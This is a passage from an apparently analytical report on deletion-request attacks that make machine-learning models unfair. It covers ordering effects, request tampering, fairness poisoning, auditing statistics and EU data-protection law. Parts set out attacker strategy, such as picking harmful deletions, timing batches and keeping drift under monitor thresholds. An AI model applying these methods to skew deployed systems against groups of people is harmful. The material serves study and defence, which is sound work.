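If the owner recomputes the Hessian for the remaining records each time, both orders end at exactly 0.125. The update is exact here because the loss is quadratic. With logistic regression, a small error would remain.

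*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out how many such steps keep the error under control when requests eventually remove a fixed share of the data. The theory covers regularised models such as logistic regression, under assumptions about the data. One step per deletion is enough if the owner keeps an accurate unpublished copy of the model and only needs each release, taken separately, to resemble retraining. Three steps per deletion are enough if the owner keeps only the published copy, which contains deliberate noise, and needs the whole series of releases to resemble retraining. If the owner takes these steps, an attacker has little to gain from the order of requests.

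Many such guarantees assume that requests do not depend on the published models. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) keeps the cost of each request from growing as requests accumulate, but its guarantee also requires requests to be independent of each other. The owner therefore has to merge coordinated requests into one group. An attacker who splits a coordinated batch into requests that look unrelated would break that condition without the owner knowing.

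The approximate methods in the student experiments differ in how much order matters. With Unrolling SGD, order makes no difference, because every gradient comes from the initial weights. The first-order update uses the current parameters. If the owner deletes record $a$ and then record $b$, the result differs from the reverse order by about

$$\tau^2\,(H_b\, g_a - H_a\, g_b),$$

where $\tau$ is the unlearning rate, and $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian of each record's loss. In the student experiments $\tau^2$ is $4 \times 10^{-10}$, so the difference for one pair is negligible. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of requests, so order could matter more over thousands of them.

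### Early or late?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, study an owner with $k$ pending requests who can process them in any order. In their simplest case, every update multiplies the parameters by the same matrix and then adds a term specific to the request. If that matrix just scales everything by $\lambda$, the final parameters are

$$w = \lambda^k w_0 + \sum_{p=1}^{k} \lambda^{k-p}\, b_{\pi_p},$$

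where $w_0$ are the starting parameters and $b_{\pi_p}$ is the term for the request in position $p$. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and ten requests, the last one counts in full and the first at only 13% of its strength. If the attacker's measure is also linear in the parameters, such as the signed difference in average logits between men and women, the best plan is to sort the requests by harm and send the worst last.

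Wang and colleagues instead measure the squared distance to a retrained model, so the effect of one request depends on the others. Finding the best order can then be computationally intractable, even when every update shrinks earlier differences.

Gradient ascent, which pushes a model to fit the deleted records less well, has the opposite tendency. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) applied the same unlearning procedure to models trained on the same data in different orders. For linear regression, they prove that gradient ascent drives the models' predictions apart exponentially as the steps continue. In language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy on a maths test varied by more than 20% between training orders. They varied the order of training, not deletion, but the same algebra would amplify a difference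 left by an early deletion. When the owner deletes whole records, the first-order update is a small step of gradient ascent, so an attacker facing this update might do slightly better by sending the worst requests first.

Experiments on deletion order give mixed results. *Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence* (2024) compares three ways of removing classes by gradient ascent on four datasets. Removing them in order of privacy risk worked clearly better than removing them all at once, which sometimes worked better than the reverse order. But in *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), splitting one large deletion from census data into five made hardly any difference. Neither experiment measured a gap between groups.

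Splitting a batch can also make an attack easier to notice. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes the model on the deleted images and altered versions of them. When the method had no access to the remaining data, accuracy fell with each request to delete 2% of the training set. An attacker who needs accuracy to hold would do better against that method with fewer, larger batches.

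### How far can a small batch move the model?

Zhao and colleagues give a limit on how much deletion can change a model's best-fitting parameters:

$$\big\|\theta^*_{\mathcal{D}} - \theta^*_{\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_f}\big\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{2L\,|\mathcal{D}_f|}{MN}$$

$N$ is the number of training records and $|\mathcal{D}_f|$ is the number deleted. $L$ limits how fast the loss on any record can change as the parameters change, and $M$ is the minimum curvature of the loss (strong convexity). The parameters must stay within a bounded region, because the slope of a strongly convex loss otherwise grows without limit and violates the limit $L$. The bound compares fully trained models, so it describes retraining and not the error of an approximate update. It doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex.

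Deleting 1% of the data moves the parameters by at most $0.02\,L/M$, which is 0.2 if $L/M$ is 10. If each student's feature vector has length at most 3, no student's logit changes by more than 0.6, so only students with a predicted chance of passing between about 35% and 65% could get a different pass-or-fail prediction. For a batch of 0.1%, that range narrows to 48.5% to 51.5%.

So under these conditions a small batch can affect only students who are already near the boundary. Ten such batches remove 1% in total, for which the limit is again 0.2, however the attacker divides the requests. The formula puts no comparable limit on AEOD, which could jump if many students of one gender are near the boundary. The formula is also loose for weakly regularised models. If $L/M$ is 1,000, the limit for removing 1% is 20, which rules out very little.

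### An attacker who alters other people's requests

In the static attack by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker submits all the requests at once to make the model misclassify chosen test records. The search uses the same kind of weights as the later attack on student data, but adds a rounding step. It passes each weight through a steep S-shaped curve that pushes it towards 0 or 1, and deletes records with a weight of at least 0.5.

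A single well-chosen batch of deletion requests can do serious damage without any use of timing. Against the first-order update, all the targeted attempts succeeded on a dataset of diabetes survey responses, compared with 4% for random deletion. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the success rates were 80% for targeted attempts and 8% for random deletion. Against SISA, targeted attempts succeeded 74% of the time on the survey data and 67% on the images, compared with 47% and 13% for random deletion.

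The sequential attack has a different kind of attacker, who owns none of the data and tampers with other people's requests as they arrive. In each request, someone asks the data owner to add, delete or modify a record. The attacker must decide whether to interfere before the next request arrives and cannot go back to it later. The attacker can slightly change the new record in an addition or modification, or turn a deletion into a modification, which leaves the person's record in the training data in altered form.

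Zhao and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions when each one affects the situation that follows. The state is the current model together with the incoming request. The attacker looks for a policy that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, \|\theta_{t+1} - \theta_{\text{tar}}\|_2\Big] + \sum_{t} k_t .$$

The target model $\theta_{\text{tar}}$ is the model the attacker wants the owner to end up with, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. The variable $k_t$ is 1 if the attacker interferes at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, so every intervention adds a penalty. This penalty makes timing matter, because the attacker saves interventions for the requests where they move the model most. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning takes the state as input and outputs a change to the request and a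 probability of making it. The attacker interferes if the probability is at least 0.5.

They tested this on sequences of 300 add, delete and modify requests with the first-order update, using a synthetic set of 10,000 records, the Adult census data, and the handwritten digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. When the attacker interfered at every step, the model moved steadily closer to the target on all three datasets. It did not approach the target when the requests were left alone or had random noise added. A policy that interfered only at selected steps brought the model nearly as close to the target as interfering at every step.

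This is evidence that an attacker can steer a model over many small updates, but the experiments measured Euclidean distance to a target model, not a gap between groups. The targets came from the static attack, which was designed to cause misclassification. An attacker could choose an unfair model as the target, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but moving the parameters closer to it would not guarantee that AEOD would widen steadily. The attacker would also need access to the owner's request system, which a student asking for deletion does not have.

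### What does watching the model add?

Cianfarani and Cohen separate two advantages a requester might have. An adaptive requester sees each updated model before choosing the next deletion, while a nonadaptive one fixes the sequence at the start. A collective requester knows the whole training set. An individual requester has to score each record without knowing which others are in it.

The comparison uses a simple population made up of subgroups, where everyone in a subgroup is identical and has the same label. The model memorises the labels it has seen and guesses the rest. Deleting copies of a subgroup's record has no effect until the last one is gone, after which the model guesses that subgroup's label and is wrong half the time.

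The requester's task is a knapsack problem, where the aim is to choose items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each subgroup is an item, its weight is its number of copies in the training data, and its value is its share of the population. The weight limit is the number of deletions allowed. A collective requester knows the weights, but an individual requester knows only their probability distribution.

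Suppose two subgroups are equally common, and the requester may delete as many records as each subgroup has on average. In a large dataset, each subgroup has about a 50% chance of being small enough to remove completely. The collective requester succeeds if at least one is small enough, which happens about 75% of the time. The individual requester has to pick one without knowing the counts and succeeds about 50% of the time. The collective requester's expected damage is therefore about 1.5 times as large.

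Watching the model helps the individual requester too, who can tell from the number of deletions needed to remove one subgroup how many deletions are left for the others. In an example with three subgroups, an adaptive requester did about 6% more expected damage than a non-adaptive one (a ratio of 1.064). This ratio and the earlier one are minimums, and the largest possible advantages are unknown. The white-box attacker on student data is a collective requester, and under full retraining can gain from watching only by stopping when the result happens to be favorable. A student who knows only one record is closer to an individual requester.

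The experiments used a ResNet18 image classifier and 25,000 images from CIFAR-10. Requesters deleted 9,000 images in nine rounds of 1,000, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each round.

| Requester | Test accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% |
| Shapley values computed once | 81.6% |
| Shapley values recomputed as deletions proceed | 62.7% |

The last row is consistent with the theorem that adaptivity adds nothing for a collective requester, because the theorem is about the best possible requester and ranking records by Shapley value is only a rule of thumb. Recomputing the values after some records are removed picks a better set. An attacker with the full training data could do the same calculation privately, retraining a copy of the model at each stage, and then send all 9,000 requests in one batch. By the order argument, the owner's retrained model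 would be just as bad on average. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from recomputing the values rather than from sending the requests gradually.

Adaptivity made almost no difference for requesters who ranked images by the model's loss or by how easily an outsider could tell that an image was in the training data. The results also depended on the unlearning method. SCRUB is an approximate method that trains a new model to imitate the old one except on the deleted data. With it, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all, and the adaptive Shapley requester had a much smaller advantage. These results all concern error, so they don't show how much adaptivity would help someone who has to keep accuracy steady.

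### Slow drift

Suppose an attacker sends ten batches of unlearning requests, and each widens the gap between men and women by 0.5 percentage points. Each increase is small, but a gap that started at 4 points ends at 9. This example assumes the effects add up, which might not be true of real batches.

| Assumption | Increase after ten batches |
|---|---|
| Every batch adds 0.5 points | 5.0 points |
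| Each batch adds 10% less than the one before | 3.3 points |
| Each batch adds 10% more than the one before | 8.0 points |
| Every batch adds 0.5 points, but each update shrinks the earlier increases by 20% | 2.2 points |

The effects might weaken because the attacker first uses up the records whose deletion does the most harm. They might grow because each remaining record in a shrinking group has more influence on how the model treats that group. They might also grow because, as Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, more members of a group may want to leave if deletions make the model work worse for them. The attacker's requests could then lead to genuine requests that widen the gap further.

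Sending the batches slowly gives the attacker a smaller average increase. If the ten batches go out monthly and each adds 0.5 points, the average increase over the ten months is 2.75 points, compared with 5 if the attacker sends everything in the first month. The loss of accuracy also comes late, because near the most accurate cut-off it grows with the square of the total shift. If each batch shifts the cut-off equally, the first causes 1% of the final loss and the tenth causes 19%. An owner would find the early batches hardest to notice.

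As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured a gap between groups growing over successive batches of adversarial requests. The closest measurements are in *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025), which covers models that learn from networks of connected records. Bias rose as the share of deleted data increased from 5% to 45%, but the deletions were random samples from a group or from the whole training set, and the test compared different shares, not an attacker's sequence of requests. In *Does ‘federated unlearning’ in AI improve data privacy*, Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald (2026) describe repeated requests that slowly degrade a shared model and carefully timed removals that bias a financial one, but only as hypothetical scenarios.

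## Why might the model's owner fail to notice?

Qian and colleagues expect owners to miss the attack because the model keeps its accuracy. Inspecting the requests or comparing the model with a retrained one would also reveal little. But measuring error rates by group would have exposed the larger effects in the student experiments, if the owner had enough students to test and knew their gender.

### Checks that miss the gap

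Overall accuracy can stay level while one group's errors rise, so an owner who watches only accuracy may see no change. In several of the student experiments, though, accuracy fell. The one-layer network lost 5.9 points on the Open University data, which is almost nine times the sampling error even if the owner tests the two models on different students, so an accuracy alarm would have caught this attack. The logistic regression lost 6.7 points on xAPI-Edu-Data, but with only 144 test students that is 1.4 times the sampling error, and an owner could attribute it to chance.

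Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, argues that owners usually audit fairness only once, at launch. The support for this comes from the tools, not from a survey of owners. AIF360 and Fairlearn, two widely used fairness toolkits, each report on a model at a single point in time. A 2017 checklist of 28 tests for production systems has seven on monitoring, none of which covers fairness. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, however, recomputes bias measures on each scheduled window of live data and alerts the owner when a window's confidence interval leaves an allowed range.

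Checking whether each request is valid doesn't expose the attack, because the harm comes from the combination of valid requests. In whole unlearning, the attacker asks for the deletion of real training records, so the owner will find every one in the training data. Looking for an unusual mix of requesters doesn't help much either. Ordinary requests are probably skewed too, and nobody has measured by how much, so the owner has no normal level to compare with. The attack may not need a visible skew anyway, since its effect in the student experiments came from which individuals the attacker picked.

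An owner might also verify unlearning by comparing the result with a model retrained without the deleted records. Under exact unlearning, a hostile batch of deletions would pass this check, because the retrained model has the same wider gap. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, built image classifiers whose data-dependent parts all have exact formulas, so the owner can delete a record by subtracting it from stored sums. The result matched retraining, up to rounding error, for all 2,400 deletion requests on three datasets. They also prove that the match holds even if the requester looks at the model before choosing each deletion.

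Comparing the updated model with a retrained one is more useful with approximate unlearning. If the update itself caused part of the harm, the retrained model would be fairer, and the owner would see the difference. Qian and colleagues did not report this comparison.

### How large a gap can an audit miss?

Suppose the university tests its model on 200 men and 200 women who passed, and the true positive rate is about 0.85 for both. The standard error of the measured gap, which is the typical size of the error from testing only a sample, is

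$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} \approx 0.036,$$

or 3.6 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, a measured gap has to reach about 7 points before it counts as evidence of a difference. A real gap of 5 points would pass that test only about 29% of the time. With 2,000 passing students in each group, the standard error is 1.1 points and the test would catch the same gap about 99% of the time.

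Telling whether a gap has grown is even harder. If the university measures the gap on 400 passing students before the deletions and on 400 different ones afterwards, both measurements contain error, and the standard error of the change is about 5 points. A real rise of 5 points would be statistically significant only about one time in six. False positive rates have the same problem, and it is worse if few students fail.

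Very small groups can make the equalized odds gap almost meaningless. Narla tested a model on COMPAS data, where the test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups was 1.000, the maximum possible. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to 0.296.

Work on sequential auditing tries to reach a verdict with fewer people. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, have an auditor query the model about one person at a time and update a statistic after each answer:

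$$\Lambda_t = \log \frac{\sup_{|\theta_a - \theta_b| > \delta} L_t(\theta_a, \theta_b)}{\sup_{|\theta_a - \theta_b| \le \delta} L_t(\theta_a, \theta_b)}$$

Here $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the two groups' rates, $\delta$ is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, and $L_t$ is the likelihood of the answers so far. The statistic compares the likelihood under the best-fitting rates whose gap exceeds $\delta$ with the likelihood under the best-fitting rates whose gap does not. The auditor declares a violation if the statistic reaches 2.77 and declares the model compliant if it falls to −1.56. Otherwise, the auditor continues until the budget of 4,000 queries or the supply of people runs out.

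One test of fairness audits used a tolerance of 5 points and ran each audit 20 times. On the Adult census data, two networks with demographic parity gaps of about 17 points failed every time, after roughly 200 queries on average. The same networks had gaps in true positive rate of 7.5 and 8.2 points. Audits of those smaller gaps ended without a verdict in 80% and 70% of runs, respectively, although they never wrongly cleared a model. An attacker who widens a gap from 4 points to 8 could likewise leave an auditor without a verdict.

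A fixed audit of all 3,362 high earners in the test data gave the correct result for both networks in every run. This was almost guaranteed, because Pitsiorlas and colleagues used the same records to define the correct result.

An owner can also see the model's raw scores, which an outside auditor often cannot. For one network on a larger census dataset, using those scores cut the average number of queries needed to audit demographic parity from 2,349 to 708. It did not consistently reduce the number needed for true positive rates, and an audit of average scores does not directly measure the gap in decisions between groups.

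### Scoring both models on the same students

An owner can avoid much of this noise by keeping a fixed audit set, made up of students with known outcomes who were not in the training data, and scoring the old and new models on it. Students whose predictions stay the same then contribute nothing to the change. Suppose the audit set has 200 men and 200 women who passed, and men already had the lower true positive rate:

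| After the deletions | Men who passed (200) | Women who passed (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed from pass to fail | 12 | 3 |
| Prediction changed from fail to pass | 2 | 3 |
| Change in true positive rate | −5 points | 0 |

The gap has grown by 5 points. If $b_g$ students in group $g$ changed from pass to fail and $c_g$ changed from fail to pass, out of $n$ in each group, the standard error of that growth is

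$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big( b_g + c_g - \frac{(b_g - c_g)^2}{n} \Big)} \approx 0.022.$$

This error is 2.2 points, less than half the error from testing on two separate sets of students, so the 5-point rise is now statistically significant. To detect such a rise four times in five, the university would need about 1,600 passing students per group in each of two separate samples, but only about 310 per group if it tested both models on one audit set. This advantage shrinks as more predictions change, and most of it would disappear if the two models disagreed about a quarter of the students.

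Retraining can change predictions even without an attack. Given the run-to-run variation of the logistic regression on Student Performance, the AEODs of two runs on identical data would typically differ by about 0.045. An owner who retrains should therefore first measure this noise by training several models on the unchanged data with different random seeds. Averaging five models before the deletions and five after would reduce the noise to about 0.02. A one-step approximate update starts from the old model and adds no such randomness, so the comparison is less noisy.

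Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, shows how misleading an audit can be without this baseline. The audits used US census survey data, and each recommended one of five training methods. Hiding some or all of the group labels during training changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, which looks like a serious effect. But rerunning the audit with a new seed, and with every label in place, changed it in 53.8%. (The rerun also drew different records, so only part of that figure is randomness in training.)

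The paired comparison requires the old model's predictions for the audit set, but the owner does not have to keep the old model itself. Discarding it is safer because it still reflects the data of people who asked for deletion. In small models built to overfit, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that someone with both the old and new versions could tell which records had been deleted, with scores of 0.89 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the new model, the same attack did no better than chance.

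### Drift over many batches

An owner who compares each model only with the one before can still miss a slow attack. In the earlier example, ten batches widen the gap from 4 to 9 points, by 0.5 points each. If the audit set has 2,000 passing students per group and each batch changes 1% of the predictions about them, one batch widens the gap by only 1.6 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. Comparing the model after ten batches with the original shows a rise of 5 standard errors, because the increase in the gap is ten times as large but the noise is only about three times as large.

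A cumulative test adds up small excesses that would each be too small to act on. One standard version is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + g_t - k\big), \qquad \text{with an alarm when } S_t > h,$$

where $g_t$ is the gap at check $t$, $k$ is a reference level and $h$ is the alarm threshold. Narla uses this test for demographic parity, with $k$ at 11 points (a common 10-point convention plus 1 point of slack) and $h$ at 10 points. Applied to the ten batches, ignoring noise, the rules would behave as follows.

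| Rule | When the alarm goes off |
|---|---|
| Gap more than 2 points wider than after the previous batch | Never |
| Gap more than 2 points wider than before the first batch | Fifth batch |
| CUSUM with Narla's settings | Never |
| CUSUM with the same slack and threshold, but measured from the starting gap of 4 points | Eighth batch |

Narla's version of the monitor raises no alert because the gap never reaches 11 points. A fixed limit checks whether the model is acceptable, and an attacker who starts with a fairly equal model can more than double the gap before crossing it. To detect manipulation, the owner has to measure changes from the model's original gap and keep that baseline across releases.

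So far, the evidence for using CUSUM to monitor fairness comes from simulation. Narla applied a bias correction to 21 combinations of model and dataset, then simulated a gradual shift that undid 60% of the correction's effect on the gap. The monitor flagged nine within two steps because the correction had never brought their gaps below the conventional limit. It flagged five more after seven or eight steps of the shift and never flagged the remaining seven. One of those seven was a logistic regression on mathematics grades from the Portuguese schools. Its gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, but too late for the monitor's running total to trigger an alarm.

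Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that remains valid however often the owner looks. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the model treats the groups differently. If the model is fair, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The paper's methods also allow for changes in the model and the population.

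In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) build monitors that update an estimate of bias after every event, some with error bounds that hold simultaneously at all times. The estimate covers the whole run so far, so it would be slow to reflect drift. After the ten batches, a running average of the gap would be only 6.75 points, while the current gap was 9.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) look for a way to avoid repeating the audit after every update. Their auditor tries to identify which models, among those the owner might switch to, have the same demographic parity gap as the audited model. They prove that this is possible for any finite set of models but not for every infinite one. An owner could in principle reject an unlearning update if the new model was not among those identified, but the method assumes that the owner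 chooses the updates, whereas an outsider influences them in this attack.

### When outcomes or group labels are missing

Checking equalized odds requires knowing each person's outcome. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that outcomes may arrive very late, as with loan defaults. A university learns who passed only when the course ends, so if it tests on current students, a harmful model could be in use for a whole term before anyone could measure its error rates. An audit set of past students avoids this delay, but it gradually becomes less like the current intake. Those students can also ask for their data to be erased, which would shrink the set.

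If the university admits only students who are predicted to pass a course, it won't find out which of the others would have passed. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that measuring disparity only among accepted people can mask the true disparity. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on outcomes, but it would miss an attack that widens the gap in error rates without changing how often the model predicts a pass for each group.

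The owner may also not know who belongs to which group. Some researchers look for groups by clustering. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applied a clustering tool to a system that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used to assess students for risk. Without demographic data, the tool found clusters of students whom the system treated unequally, and these clusters were marked by vocational education and living close to parents. Aggregate figures from the national statistics office linked both traits to a non-European migration background. The method depends on such proxies, so if men and women are spread evenly over the clusters, a gap between them could grow without any cluster standing out.

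*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) instead combines separate datasets, none of which holds everything the auditor needs, and works out which gaps are consistent with all of them. The range can be wide. If a census shows that half the students in a district are men, and the university's records show that the model predicts a pass for 60% of the district's students, the rate for men could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Further data would narrow the range, but it could easily still be too wide to reveal a rise of a few points in the gap.

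An owner who doesn't know which group each person belongs to can still work out the most the gap could have grown, using the number of changed predictions and how many people in each group passed. A group's true positive rate cannot move by more than the share of its passing members whose predictions changed. If an audit set has 200 men and 200 women who passed, and only four predictions about them changed, the gap cannot have grown by more than 2 points. If 20 changed, it could have grown by up to 10 points, and the owner has a reason to look further.

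### May the owner hold sensitive data for bias checks?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, religious beliefs and health, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Most of the student experiments measured the gap by gender, which is not on the list, so a European university could check that gap under the ordinary rules for personal data. Checking a gap by race or disability is harder because race is a special category and disability normally counts as health data.

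*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) examines a narrow exception in Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act. As originally written, the exception let providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those who develop them or have them developed, process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It didn't cover organisations that only use such systems, or systems outside the high-risk class.

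The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI) came into force on 27 July 2026. It deleted Article 10(5) and moved the exception to a new Article 4a, which extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. A university could therefore rely on it whether or not its pass predictor counts as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended in a joint opinion that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the strict necessity test.

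Several conditions in Article 4a affect monitoring. The owner may use special categories of data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, so an owner with a properly anonymised audit set would have to use that first. The owner may not give other parties access to the data, which makes it hard to bring in an outside auditor. The owner must also secure the data, restrict access to it, and record why it was needed.

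The deletion rule may be the biggest obstacle to a fixed baseline. The owner must delete the sensitive data "once the bias has been corrected" or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. But a paired comparison needs each audit student's group every time a new batch arrives. An owner who finds and repairs a gap may then have to delete the group labels needed to detect the next one. Article 4a does not directly address continuous monitoring, so it is unclear how strictly the rule applies to an owner who expects further attacks.

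The new article permits bias checks for systems outside the high-risk class and for organisations that only use a high-risk system, but it expressly does not require them. Many owners could therefore lawfully never check their models for bias.

### Can the owner delay or refuse a request?

Under Article 12(3) of the GDPR, an organisation must respond to a request without undue delay and within one month, and can extend this by two months if the complexity and number of requests make it necessary. A month is long enough for the owner to produce a candidate model and score it on an audit set before using it on anyone.

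Refusing a request is much harder. Article 12(5) of the GDPR allows an organisation to refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded" or "excessive", but the regulation defines neither term, as the National Law Review points out. In the leading case, a man living in Austria signed up for a German optician's newsletter and, 13 days later, asked for access to his personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) that an organisation may refuse such a request as abusive if the person made it solely to claim compensation afterwards.

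The law firm HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive?* explains that even a first data subject access request can be excessive, and that the requester's intent, which the organisation must prove, matters more than the number of requests. Relevant circumstances include the requester's conduct and how soon they made the request after providing their data. Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler a review of the DSAR mechanism* adds that each refusal needs its own documented evidence and that the Brillen Rottler judgment does not permit blanket refusals.

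The case was about access, but Article 12(5) also covers erasure, so the same test should apply. It might help against an attacker who opened hundreds of accounts and asked for deletion two weeks later. It would be little use against students who enrolled years ago and have an ordinary reason to leave. The owner can't infer a student's motive from a high influence score, which only measures how the deletion would change the model. The owner would also have to prove abuse for each person, although the harm comes from the whole batch. Fulfilling the requests and then repairing the model is legally safer than refusing them.

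### Is the attack hard to detect in principle?

The gap widens only if the model changes its predictions about people, so an owner who knows each person's group and has a large enough audit set can in principle detect this by counting those changes. In the Open University experiments, even the weaker attacks through surrogate models raised AEOD by about 0.06. That is about four times the sampling error of a simple before-and-after comparison, if the test students were spread fairly evenly over gender and outcome. The attack therefore escapes notice mostly because of how owners usually monitor their models, although no experiment has yet included an owner who looks for it.

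Even a careful owner could still miss some changes. For a group with a few dozen members, even a paired comparison can miss a change of several points. The owner also has to guess which groups to compare, and each additional comparison adds a risk of false alarms. Twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average. An attacker who learned which students were in the audit set could choose deletions that didn't change the predictions about them, so the owner should keep the set's membership secret.

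An owner may be able to show that the model has become less fair, but proving that someone widened the gap on purpose is much harder. Genuine students could have sent the same requests, and exact unlearning would have produced the same model.

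## Which other attack settings have been tested, and how close are they to real systems?

The attack on student data combines two ideas that other researchers have mostly tested separately. Some have made models unfair by adding records to the training data, and others have used unlearning requests to cause damage besides unfairness.

### Making a model unfair by adding records

Poisoning attacks on a model's fairness came before attempts to do the same through unlearning. Solans and colleagues published one in 2020, Mehrabi and colleagues followed later that year, and in 2021 Van and colleagues attacked models trained to be fair. Most early attacks find harmful records by following the gradient of a loss, so they don't work on models without gradients, such as decision trees. The anchoring attack of Mehrabi and colleagues needs no gradients. The attacker takes a successful member of the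 disadvantaged group and an unsuccessful member of the advantaged group, swaps their outcomes, and adds copies of the altered records to the training data.

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, choose the records more carefully. Their attacker wants a model that predicts success for everyone in the advantaged group and failure for everyone in the other, and builds up the poisoned data in batches:

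1. Train a surrogate model on the training data and any records added so far.
2. Estimate which group's records would now do more to separate the two groups, and add to that group.
3. Pick real people in that group whose predictions go against the goal. In the university example, where women pass more often, these are women whom the model expects to fail or men whom it expects to pass.
4. Add copies of their records with the outcome changed to the one the attacker wants for that group, and repeat.

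Chan and Tong prove that this kind of poisoning can succeed completely against naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent once the outcome is known. Write $s=1$ for the advantaged group and $Y=1$ for success. The model gives a member of group $s$ the outcome the attacker wants if

$$\frac{\Pr(Y=s)}{\Pr(Y=1-s)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(S=s\mid Y=s)}{\Pr(S=s\mid Y=1-s)}\cdot\prod_i\frac{\Pr(x_i\mid Y=s)}{\Pr(x_i\mid Y=1-s)} > 1.$$

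If the attacker balances the two outcomes and spreads the other features evenly, the outer factors approach 1 while the middle one grows without limit, so group membership determines every prediction. The proof does not limit how many records the attacker can add.

The experiments tested four kinds of model, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table gives the rise in the equalized odds gap, followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences between groups in true and false positive rates, so it is never smaller than AEOD, which averages them.

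| Model | German credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | +0.45, −41.0 | +0.83, −40.5 | +0.78, −41.9 |
| Logistic regression | +0.83, −23.5 | +0.83, −24.4 | +0.77, −28.1 |
| Decision tree | +0.77, −21.5 | +0.73, −20.5 | +0.78, −30.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | +0.32, −18.5 | +0.75, −24.9 | +0.16, −4.4 |

These gaps are very large, but the attacker had to double the training set to get them, and any owner would notice most of the accuracy losses. The table doesn't support the paper's abstract, which describes "a small fraction" of added records and an accuracy loss comparable to or slightly worse than that of earlier attacks.

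The attack's goal makes large losses in accuracy likely. A model that predicted purely by gender would be correct for 61.5% of people in the German credit training data, 58.9% in the drug data and 50.8% in COMPAS. The rule for choosing among 100 candidate datasets also does little to protect accuracy, because it compares percentage changes. A rise in the gap from 0.2 to 1 counts as a 400% gain, while a fall in accuracy from 80% to 50% counts as only a 37.5% loss.

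The older anchoring attack was better hidden in one case. Its version that selects for accuracy widened the gap for logistic regression on COMPAS by 0.34, while accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. This also required doubling the training set, and the same attack slightly narrowed the gap for a decision tree.

### What does an attacker gain by deleting instead?

Deleting a record can shift a model more than adding one. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 men in the training data passed, and the attacker wants to lower their pass rate to 40%. That takes 250 added records of invented men who failed, but only 167 deletions of men who passed. Adding can shift the model more if few people in the group pass. Raising the pass rate of 1,000 men from 20% to 30% takes 333 deletions of men who failed, but only 143 added records of men who passed.

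Deletion also leaves no false data for the owner to find. An attacker can submit the requests after the model has passed its launch tests, whereas data poisoning usually has to happen before training.

The main disadvantage of a deletion attack is that it can use only existing records that someone is entitled to have deleted, whereas a poisoner can invent whatever record is most useful and add it many times. To make gender predict the outcome perfectly by deletion alone, an attacker would have to remove everyone who breaks the pattern, which is 38.5% of the German credit training data and 49% of COMPAS.

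An attacker could combine data poisoning with deletion requests. In camouflaged poisoning, which Di and colleagues proposed in 2022, the attacker adds harmful records along with others that cancel their effect, and later asks for the cancelling records to be deleted. Applied to fairness, this might let a model pass its launch audit and become unfair afterwards. Exact unlearning would not prevent the attack, because retraining removes the cancelling records and leaves the harmful ones. The attack seems worth testing on fairness because the attacker doesn't need to control existing people's records.

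### Requests that destroy accuracy

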